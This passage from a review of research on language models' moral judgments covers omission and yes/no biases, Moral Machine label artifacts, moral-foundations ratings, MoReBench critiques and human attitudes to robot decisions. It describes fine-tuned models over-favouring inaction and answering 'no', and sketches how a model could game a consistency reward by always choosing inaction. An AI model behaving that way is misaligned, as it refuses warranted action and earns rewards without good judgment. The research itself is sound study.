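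Eight models had to answer each version separately with only "yes" or "no". The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model refused to intervene both times, intervened both times or favoured the same outcome.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
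| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The numbers in the names of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models give their size in billions of adjustable values. In all three families, the larger model had less omission bias than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues rightly do not call this a general law, since there are only three comparisons and developers may have trained the models within a family differently.

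Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3.5 27B, because it often intervened in both versions. Among five other models studied by Lee and colleagues, Grok 4.3 similarly had a lower omission rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11.9 versus 17.9 percent) but favoured the same outcome in fewer pairs (73 versus 82 percent). The omission rates of the other three were 6.0 percent for GPT-4o, 22.0 percent for DeepSeek Chat and 25.2 percent for GLM-4.6.

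The first eight models had an average omission rate of 30 percent, but Lee and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases. On a random sample of all the dilemmas they had rewritten, the average was about 17 percent. Six of the eight models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Lee and colleagues then gave the eight models four different instructions:

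- **Reason first:** think step by step and then answer.
- **State a principle first:** put a general moral position on the situation into one sentence, without mentioning the action in the question, and then apply it.
- **Argue the opposite:** give a tentative answer, make the best case against it and then give a final answer.
- **Imagine the reverse:** give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed and then give a final answer to the original question.

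The average results, again in percentages of pairs, were as follows.

| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Reason first | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Argue the opposite | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Imagine the reverse | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague illegally gives medicine to poor patients for free. One version asked whether the doctor should report the colleague, and the other asked whether the doctor should withdraw a report already made. With no instruction, Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" to both. When it reasoned first, it still answered "no" to reporting the colleague but "yes" to withdrawing the report, so the patients would keep getting the medicine in both versions.

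Telling models to reason before answering reduced omission bias in all eight. Telling them to state a principle first reduced it in six, but the omission rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49 to 90 percent. Most of the gap between the two instructions comes from this one small model. Without it, the average omission rate was about 11 percent with either instruction, and consistency was slightly higher when models stated a principle first (76 percent) than when they reasoned first (74 percent).

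Psychologists proposed arguing the opposite in 1984 as a way to correct human judgment, but it increased omission bias in six of the eight models. Imagining the reverse increased it in all eight. Lee and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model tends to answer "no" first and then produces reasons for that answer. This is plausible because a language model generates each word based on the preceding text, including its own tentative answer. But they did not test having a model give a tentative answer and then simply answer again, so it is unclear how much of the increase in bias came from answering early.

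Imagining the reverse may also have failed for a simpler reason. The model was told to judge the reversed version without carrying over its first conclusion. A person who notices that her answers conflict has a reason to revise one of them, but the model was not asked to compare its two judgments or make them agree. Showing a model both versions together and asking for one policy might work better.

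### When omission bias turns into action bias

Lee and colleagues also tracked how individual pairs changed when models reasoned before answering. Without an instruction, the eight models had shown omission bias in 522 pairs, 517 of which had usable answers after the models reasoned first. In 270 of these, the model now favoured the same outcome in both versions. In 174 it still chose not to intervene both times, and in 73 it switched to intervening both times. So about a fifth of the pairs that no longer showed omission bias now showed action bias. In terms of the earlier formula, the model in these pairs went from giving too much weight to harm from acting to giving it too little.

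The averages also suggest that reasoning before answering made some previously consistent answers inconsistent. The action rate rose by about 8 percentage points, and the 73 pairs account for only about 4 of them. Most of the remaining increase must have come from pairs that the model had originally answered consistently. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B reasoned first, its action rate rose from 4.6 to 16.5 percent, and it became less consistent overall, although a designer who measured only omission bias would have seen an improvement, from 11.0 to 8.7 percent.

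Citing moral principles did not guarantee consistency either. When models reasoned first, they named a moral theory or a principle such as autonomy in 38 percent of the pairs that became consistent and 44 percent of those that switched to action bias. A model can apparently cite one principle to justify starting something and another to justify stopping it.

Lee and colleagues chose consistency across the two versions as the standard for this method. Their instructions didn't name any moral principles, so the models used ones they had picked up in training, which nobody had chosen. Developers can be more specific, and some AI companies publish documents that set out the values they want their models to follow. If an instruction named a principle, others could at least dispute it. Without a named principle, two models could both become perfectly consistent while one always reported the colleague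 and the other never did.

### Changing the training

An instruction doesn't change the model itself, so the bias can return when the instruction is missing. Training could make the correction permanent. Lee and colleagues tested only instructions and suggest training as the next step. They did not study which stage of training produces omission bias.

If designers showed a model both versions of many dilemmas separately and rewarded it whenever it favoured the same outcome in both, it could earn every reward by answering "yes" whenever the question asked about stopping something and "no" otherwise. It would then always favour the outcome in which nobody carries out the act. It would let the deer suffer and never report a colleague, whatever the colleague had done, yet its omission rate on the paired-frame test would be zero.

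To prevent this, developers would also have to reward good outcomes, and someone would have to judge which outcomes are good. They could ask ethicists, as the Andersons did, or survey the public, but the model would then learn any bias those people shared. Developers would also need to test the trained model on dilemmas with different wording and on some with no default, such as a choice between two buttons. The trick would not help the model there, because neither button stops anything.

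## Do today's language models reason about morality differently from people?

Nobody built today's language models to be free of human biases. We can compare them with people to learn what training on human writing and raters' scores produces, but not how an agent designed without omission bias or partiality would behave.

A model can differ from people in its verdicts, in the considerations it identifies and in what changes its answers. Each needs its own test, because a model might reach the same verdicts as people on every dilemma for quite different reasons. If a model always picks the first option listed, its choices aren't moral verdicts that can be compared with people's.

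### Leaving a job and helping a roommate

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 problems. Nine were collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow an assisted suicide. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, none of which is recent as of late 2026.

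The models were more altruistic than people in the collective-action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan reports that they favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so stricter deontology can't fully explain the preference.

The models' altruism may partly reflect the same tendency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares people's and models' answers to questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but when it meant carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average.

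The second study, with 474 people, distinguished a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no". If a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", it may favour inaction, or it may tend to answer "no" to any question. When the question is changed to "Should I keep quiet?", a model that favours inaction will answer "yes", while one that tends to answer "no" will do so again. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in most of the models. People also favoured inaction but had no general tendency to answer "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception.

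The paired-frame test that Lee and colleagues used would count a bias toward the word "no" as omission bias. A model with that bias would answer "no" both when asked whether to start an act and when asked whether to stop it.

In the third study, 491 people and the models considered everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and when you ask whether to stay on it. Switching between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, or about two to seven times as much.

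### Training for good behaviour

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The first had only been pretrained, the second had been trained further (fine-tuned) to work as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

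The pretrained version did not show omission bias even though it was trained on human writing, which is surprising if one expects models to pick up the bias from that writing. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had induced the bias. He also said that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such problems. That seems right, because a rater normally sees one answer at a time. "No, don't leave the call" may look sensible on its own, and the rater never learns that the model would also have said no if asked whether to stay.

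The comparison covers one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the fine-tuning caused the biases. Developers may have rewarded caution, for example, or their training examples may have contained more refusals. Pretrained models are also hard to question, because they continue a text without necessarily answering the question in it. But Centaur was fine-tuned too and did not have the biases, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce them. Companies may be able to avoid them by changing what they train on.

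Language models also lean towards "no" outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content. It instead found a bias towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

### What pulls the newest models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten much newer models: five Claude models (including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), three GPT models (including GPT-5.6 Luna) and two Gemini models. Each answered questions about up to 20 established dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning, for 1.35 million trials in total. Huang did not test people, so the results show how consistent the models' answers are but not how closely they match ours.

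The method uses a pair of opposite questions, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Let *p* be the chance that the model endorses an option when endorsing it means saying "yes", and *q* the chance when it means saying "no". The average of *p* and *q* estimates what the model favours, and the difference, *p* − *q*, measures the effect of the question's form. A model with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9 endorses the option 60 percent of the time on average, but the difference is −0.6, so a researcher who asked only one of the questions would get a misleading figure of 30 or 90 percent.

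When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first and "yes" was printed before "no", its difference was −0.91, close to the limit of −1. Huang then reversed the order to separate two effects. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of the difference, and a preference for the last option accounted for 0.21. With "no" printed first, the two effects opposed each other and the difference shrank to −0.49. Huang could not decode all of this model's answers, so the exact size is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

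GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost free of bias on the same test, with a difference of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. It tended to agree both that it approved of an option and that it opposed the same option. The yes–no test had missed this, perhaps because the tendency to agree and some tendency to avoid the word "yes" roughly cancelled out. Sonnet 5 also tended to affirm what was proposed, with pulls of 0.26 and 0.32 in two settings.

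The finding that models say "no" too often does not hold for all current systems. All ten models had some measurable bias of form in every setting, but it differed from model to model, and newer models were not reliably better. Reasoning helped some of them a lot. It brought Sonnet 4.5's difference 0.70 closer to zero, and with maximum reasoning Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind. Luna's bias towards agreeing fell from 0.42 but was still 0.22. Asking for a little reasoning often had no effect because the models frequently skipped it. Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99 percent of calls at its low setting.

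These pulls matter most when a model is close to undecided. If it strongly favours one option, neither the option's wording nor its position will change the answer, so firm opinions can easily be mistaken for resistance to bias. Gemini 3 Flash seemed unaffected by the form of yes–no questions, but it was near a tie on only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison, and Huang's analysis suggests that it had two large pulls in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini is better evidence of resistance, because it was near a tie on 17 of the 18 and still wasn't swayed by the word "yes" or "no".

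The models still seem to have fairly stable preferences. Huang also had them rate each option on numerical scales and describe their decision in their own words. The models chose an option in 97.5 percent of the written answers, and the typical correlation between those answers and the ratings was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People who use a model for moral advice would therefore do better to ask what it would do and why than to ask for a yes or no. Huang compared cost-benefit reasoning with rule-following and did not separate action from inaction, so this does not show that omission bias disappears in free text.

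### Cars with failed brakes

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, participants choose who dies when a car's brakes fail, for example two elderly men crossing on a red light or a family inside the car. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on such choices, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Most models received 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each.

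Each score measures how much a feature changed the chance of sparing a group. A score of 0.6 for humans over pets means a respondent is 60 percentage points more likely to spare a group of humans than a group of pets. A negative score means the opposite preference. The last column covers Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which behaved alike.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus group |
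|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | About −0.5 |

Most of the larger models agreed with people about saving more lives and putting humans before pets, but they often held these preferences more strongly. The models may be applying moral principles too rigidly, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto worry, but the scores don't establish this because the human scores average over people who disagree. If 80 percent of participants always saved the humans and 20 percent always saved the pets, the average score would be 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), even though every participant was completely rigid. A model with a score above 0.9 may therefore be no more extreme than a typical person. Researchers would have to compare models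 with individual people to find out.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto also combined nine such preferences into a single distance from human judgment. The closest model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6, and two small Gemma 2 models had distances of about 2. Among open models, the larger ones tended to be closer to people. But a model that chose at random would score zero on every preference, and the human scores put its distance at about 1.1 or 1.2. The median open model was at 1.2. So part of what looks like growing agreement with people may just be that larger models stop choosing haphazardly. Updates did not reliably bring models closer either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1.

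### When (A) replaces Case 1

A more serious problem is that these results may depend on how the options are labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, which had put similar scenarios to four models. They reproduced its results for Llama 2, then changed the names of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's apparent moral preferences reversed, and it chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

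A model that always picks the same label should show no moral preferences if the scenarios are balanced, so Oh and Demberg checked how the scenarios had been generated and found that they were not balanced. When the choice was between a larger and a smaller group, "Case 1" favoured the larger group about three-quarters of the time. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, the option favouring each group always had the same label. A model could therefore appear to favour pedestrians only because it always picked the same label.

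bin Ahmad and Takemoto generated their scenarios by the earlier method and reused some of the earlier results, so their study may well have the same flaw. One of their stranger findings would then have a simple explanation. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with a score of −0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7. It is possible that an update reversed the model's view of pedestrians, but it seems more likely that it changed which label the model preferred. The scores for pedestrians in the table deserve the same suspicion.

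Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models, with changes as small as a different separator between sections. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 percent of cases, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3 percent. They conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas and that earlier conclusions about their moral judgments do not hold.

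The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did have some stable preferences. Oh and Demberg also looked at scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted how often the answers to three versions of a question were not all the same. Answers chosen by coin toss would differ 75 percent of the time. Llama's answers differed in 70 percent of the cases about men and women, so it had hardly any stable preference there. They differed in only 16 percent of the cases about humans and pets, and in 22 percent of those about larger and smaller groups. These last two preferences survived most changes to the prompt, and they are also the ones on which the models agreed best with people. The evidence for unusual preferences, such as favouring unfit people, is much weaker.

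People have wondered whether models are more utilitarian than humans. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that human participants had already answered, worded identically. The two models gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas and deontological answers to others, with no consistent leaning. Identical wording makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a label that no person would notice may sway a model. Both models are also old now.

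### Disloyal employees and rotary phones

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong acts were from 0 to 4, rather than choose between two labels. He used moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which groups moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models rated 116 short descriptions of someone violating one of these foundations or merely breaking a social convention. In one, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample from 2015.

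The models ranked the kinds of offence in roughly the same order as people did. They rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Most models rated breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, as not wrong, but those from Meta and xAI rated them at least as severely as people did.

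As models from the same company became larger and more capable, they generally moved further from the human average. This seems to contradict bin Ahmad and Takemoto, who found that larger models were closer to people. The studies may be measuring different things. Even a small model can respond sensibly to a single short description, but small models handle the car scenarios badly because these contain several conflicting details and two labels. Once a model is good enough to answer consistently, its remaining differences from people are more likely to reflect its training. This is consistent with bin Ahmad and Takemoto's finding that GPT-4o was slightly further from people than GPT-4.

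Although the models' ratings differed from the average American's, they could still fall well within the range of human opinion. Liberals in the United States tend to give care and fairness more weight than loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the models differed from the average in the same direction. Kirgis did not compare the models with liberal respondents separately.

A model that judges disloyalty leniently is somewhat closer to the impartial judge that Dietrich and others hoped for, though apparently by accident. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. If so, the models may give more weight to honesty rather than less to loyalty. Cases in which loyalty requires no deception could test this. He calls his results preliminary because he had few questions, few answers per model and only one human sample. The newest models he tested,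 such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025.

Together with Cheung and colleagues' results, this suggests that training does not affect all human biases in the same way. The models seem less partial than people in some respects but more reluctant to act. An engineer who wanted an unbiased agent would still have to correct that reluctance.

### What philosophers list and what models list

It is hard to tell from a verdict which considerations went into it. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents 1,000 moral dilemmas as a test of how models reason, not just what they conclude. Professional philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each dilemma, typically with 10 to 30 criteria, such as whether the answer identifies everyone affected. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Even strong models met only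 about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this compares two different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, but the models wrote actual answers, and a good answer leaves things out. So they asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them. The table gives percentages, weighted by the importance of each point.

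| Model | Points in its own marking scheme | Points in its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than MoReBench suggested. The three strongest models captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, so they rarely overlook what an expert would raise. But Mistral 7B, a small and old model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either noticing moral considerations in a written dilemma is so easy that nearly any model can do it, or the judging model accepted matches too easily. In both cases, the test is weak evidence of whether one model reasons better than another. The essays separate the strong models from the weak ones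 more clearly.

The models also listed points that the philosophers had not. Zhu and Lazar counted these in 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own there. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made, a ratio of 2.26. On average, each model made about five points per dilemma that the philosophers had not, and the philosophers made about two that the model had not.

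Most of the models' lead in total points came from advice on how to reason or present an answer, such as connecting the conclusion to the argument or separating facts from assumptions. The models made 2,559 points of this kind and the philosophers made 542. The models also made many more points about uncertainty. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, or the obligations of a role, the totals are close, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar admit that some people would not regard advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

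There were some differences in substance. The philosophers more often mentioned general duties and effects on careers and institutions, while the models more often raised deception, dignity and humiliation. GPT-5.4 helped identify which points were unique and also had the highest ratio of any model, so it would be good to have people check a sample.

Zhu and Lazar finally argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 find criteria that required one particular line of argument and rewrite them more generally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average essay score from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, since a few combined several requirements. But looser criteria are also easier to meet, and the revised test barely distinguishes the tiny Gemma 3 4B, which scored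 89.0, from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 90.2. Nobody asked philosophers to write essays under the same conditions, so we don't know what a competent person would score on either version.

### Acceptable answers and good reasons

A neat written dilemma also makes the model's task easier, because its writer has already chosen the details that matter and left out most of the rest. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticise existing tests for relying too much on such scenarios. A transplant surgeon, by contrast, has a file of hundreds of facts and must recognise that the donor's smoking matters and his postcode does not. Irrelevant details do seem to affect models. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

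*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that declines to harm anyone only because it has learned to say "no" performs well until it gets a question where the morally appropriate answer is "yes". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests only check whether a model's judgments match those of people.

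The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a system on every case it will meet. According to an article from UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, the roadmap argues that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale. The article gives the example of deciding who should receive an organ. A hospital could get some of that evidence by changing one fact at a time. If the model's answer changes with a better tissue match but not with the order in which the patients are presented, the model is at least responding to the right things. This test would not show whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

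Most current models would fail part of this test if they had to answer in one word, as Huang's results show, but would do much better if they could answer freely. People would fail parts of it too, since the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied showed framing effects. The yes–no wording that affects models hardly affects people, but this does not show that people are steadier in general, because researchers have rarely tested both on the same range of rewordings. Zhu and Lazar recommend giving people and models the same tasks in future, which would also show whether models are swayed by the same things as people.

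## Do the same moral norms apply to people and artificial agents?

People could hold a machine to different moral rules from a person facing the same choice. Psychologists can test whether people do this, but they can't test whether people should, because even if most people let a robot do something they forbid a person to do, they might be wrong.

### The repairman and the repair robot

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues compared people's moral judgments of a human and a robot in a version of the trolley problem. Four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them all unless it is switched to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Some participants read that a repairman could switch the train, and others read that an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" could. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants were more likely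 to say that the robot should sacrifice the one miner than that the repairman should. They also blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

The finding about blame has held up better than the one about what the robot should do. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) described three more studies in which people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found similar judgments of robots in Japan and the United States. But *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that in thirteen studies Malle's group published in 2025, people held humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. The main difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for inaction.

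People can apply the same norm to two agents and still blame them differently, because an excuse reduces blame without making the act right. Someone who thinks the repairman should have pulled the switch can still imagine his panic and forgive him, but a robot doesn't panic, so it lacks that excuse. If this carries over to other AI systems, people will forgive a language model's tendency towards inaction less readily than they forgive the same fault in each other.

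Chen and Xie repeated the mine dilemma in August 2025 with 1,002 American adults and added two versions. In one, participants read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the other, they judged whether the engineers should program it to switch the train. The table shows the percentage of participants who approved.

| Whose decision participants judged | Switching is permissible | Switching is what should happen |
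|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| The robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| The robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

The gap of 5.6 percentage points between the robot and the repairman could easily be due to chance. But with only about 250 people per version, the true gap could also be as large as 13 points, so this doesn't refute the 2015 result.

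Approval was 8 to 13 points lower when the programmers were mentioned than when the robot was described alone. The difference between the programmed robot and the repairman is less certain, especially when people judged what should happen. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, and people may dislike the rule more than the single act. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all.

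The participants' written reasons weakly support both explanations. When the story mentioned the programmers, 12.4 percent of answers about the robot objected to a robot making the decision, compared with 7.6 percent when it did not. The difference between killing and letting die came up in 14.2 percent of answers about the repairman and 12.0 percent of those about the engineers, but in only 7.2 percent of those about the robot, whether or not the story mentioned its programmers. A language model sorted the answers, so these figures are tentative. If they are right, people might accept a robot without omission bias until they think about the engineers who built it that way.

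### When the numbers don't decide

The results also depend on the dilemma. Scheutz and Malle point out that the original mine story emphasised that the one death was a side effect. They tested a story in which the agent uses one person as a means of saving four. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, which used dilemmas like this and found that people were more willing to say that a robot should make the sacrifice than that a human should.

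That suggests people want robots to be more utilitarian, but other dilemmas suggest the opposite. Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on dividing scarce resources, in which people more often said that fairness should come before total welfare when an AI system was deciding than when a human was. *Innocence over utilitarianism* covers eight experiments with 3,752 participants, using a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. So even people who would want a robot to switch the train might be dissatisfied with a machine that allocated hearts purely by the number of lives saved.

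Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that the difference was the same for humans and machines. This result is hard to reconcile with the extra blame for reluctant robots, unless people reserve their sympathy for humans who face a real dilemma and have little for humans who simply do wrong.

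In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues argued more generally that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a dog and hits a cyclist. People may blame her less because she meant well, but judge a self-driving car that did the same by the cyclist's injuries. This standard would penalize an artificial agent for good gambles that fail. If it passed up a certain rescue of 100 people for an even chance of saving 300 and failed, it would get little credit for choosing the option that saves more people on average.

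The standards people apply to humans and machines may move closer together as AI systems come to seem more capable. Chen and Xie cite a later study by Hidalgo with Zhang and Conway, in which people judged machines more by their intentions when they thought the machines were more capable of planning and acting.

### Should a machine decide at all?

All these studies assume that the machine is already making the decision. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether people want machines to make such decisions. In each of their first four studies, about 240 participants from the United States and Canada rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a human or a machine to make a decision.

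| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life and death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery story, a boy will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the boy dies. People objected more to the computer, even though the decision and the result were the same. The aversion persisted in later studies where the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray conclude that people are not simply assuming machines will choose badly.

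I would be a stronger conclusion if the participants had judged only the case in front of them.

They rated whether the computer should make such decisions in general. Someone can accept that it chose well once and still expect it to do worse next time.

Participants in the parole study also rated the computer's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5 and the human committee's at 3.70, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion to letting the computer decide. But in a later study, making the machine seem more able to feel did not make people more willing to let it decide. Greater expertise reduced the aversion only when the description made that expertise very obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also reduced it. The studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, so the ratings might be different today.

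### Advice that people expect but distrust

People also distrust AI systems that only give moral advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, on advisors of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. In the first, participants read a dilemma about killing one person to save several, followed by advice from a human expert or an AI system. Both gave the same reasons. Participants trusted the AI system less, were less willing to rely on it again and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. Even when they agreed with the AI system, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human.

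The second study included dilemmas about partiality. In one, an engineer has planned a week of volunteer house-building, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. In another, a father can give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Of the participants, 22 percent favoured the impartial option and 67 percent favoured helping the person closer to home. Participants had less trust in advisors who recommended the impartial option, whether the advisor was human or AI.

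Participants also expected the AI system to be the more utilitarian advisor, and its advice surprised them more when it wasn't utilitarian. In the last study, participants saw four unnamed advisors and guessed which was most likely to be artificial. Nearly half (48.5 percent) picked the one that always recommended killing one person to save others. They most trusted the advisor that never recommended this.

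People expect a machine to be impartial but trust it less when it is. Two findings make this less paradoxical. First, human advisors also lose trust when they give the same advice. People trust machines less to begin with, but impartiality does not seem to reduce that trust more than it reduces trust in humans. Second, when Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, the distrust of advisors who recommended impartial helping disappeared, which suggests that participants distrusted them mainly because they thought the advice was wrong. Distrust of advisors who recommended killing for the greater good remained, and it was stronger towards humans than towards AI systems.

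"Expect" also has two meanings here. Malle's participants said what a robot ought to do, while Myers and Everett's revealed what they thought an AI system would do. Someone can predict that a machine will send the engineer away from her mother without wanting it to.

### Prohibitions that may not bind robots

The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that robots should act like consequentialists even if consequentialism is false. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

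1. Deontological prohibitions, such as the one against killing one person to save five, apply only to moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. A robot that kills one person to save five therefore breaks no prohibition.
4. Its behaviour can still have better or worse results, so it should do whatever has the best results.

A landslide illustrates the third and fourth steps. Landslides have no duties, so one that kills a single villager does nothing wrong, but it is still better than one that kills five.

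But Talbot, Jenkins and Purves also argue that it is sometimes wrong to create robots that act like consequentialists, because the people who create them are moral agents and do have duties. Chen and Xie's participants seem to have thought similarly when the story mentioned the engineers. The philosophers add that a designer who is unsure which moral theory is true may be permitted, and sometimes required, to build a robot that follows a theory she thinks is false.

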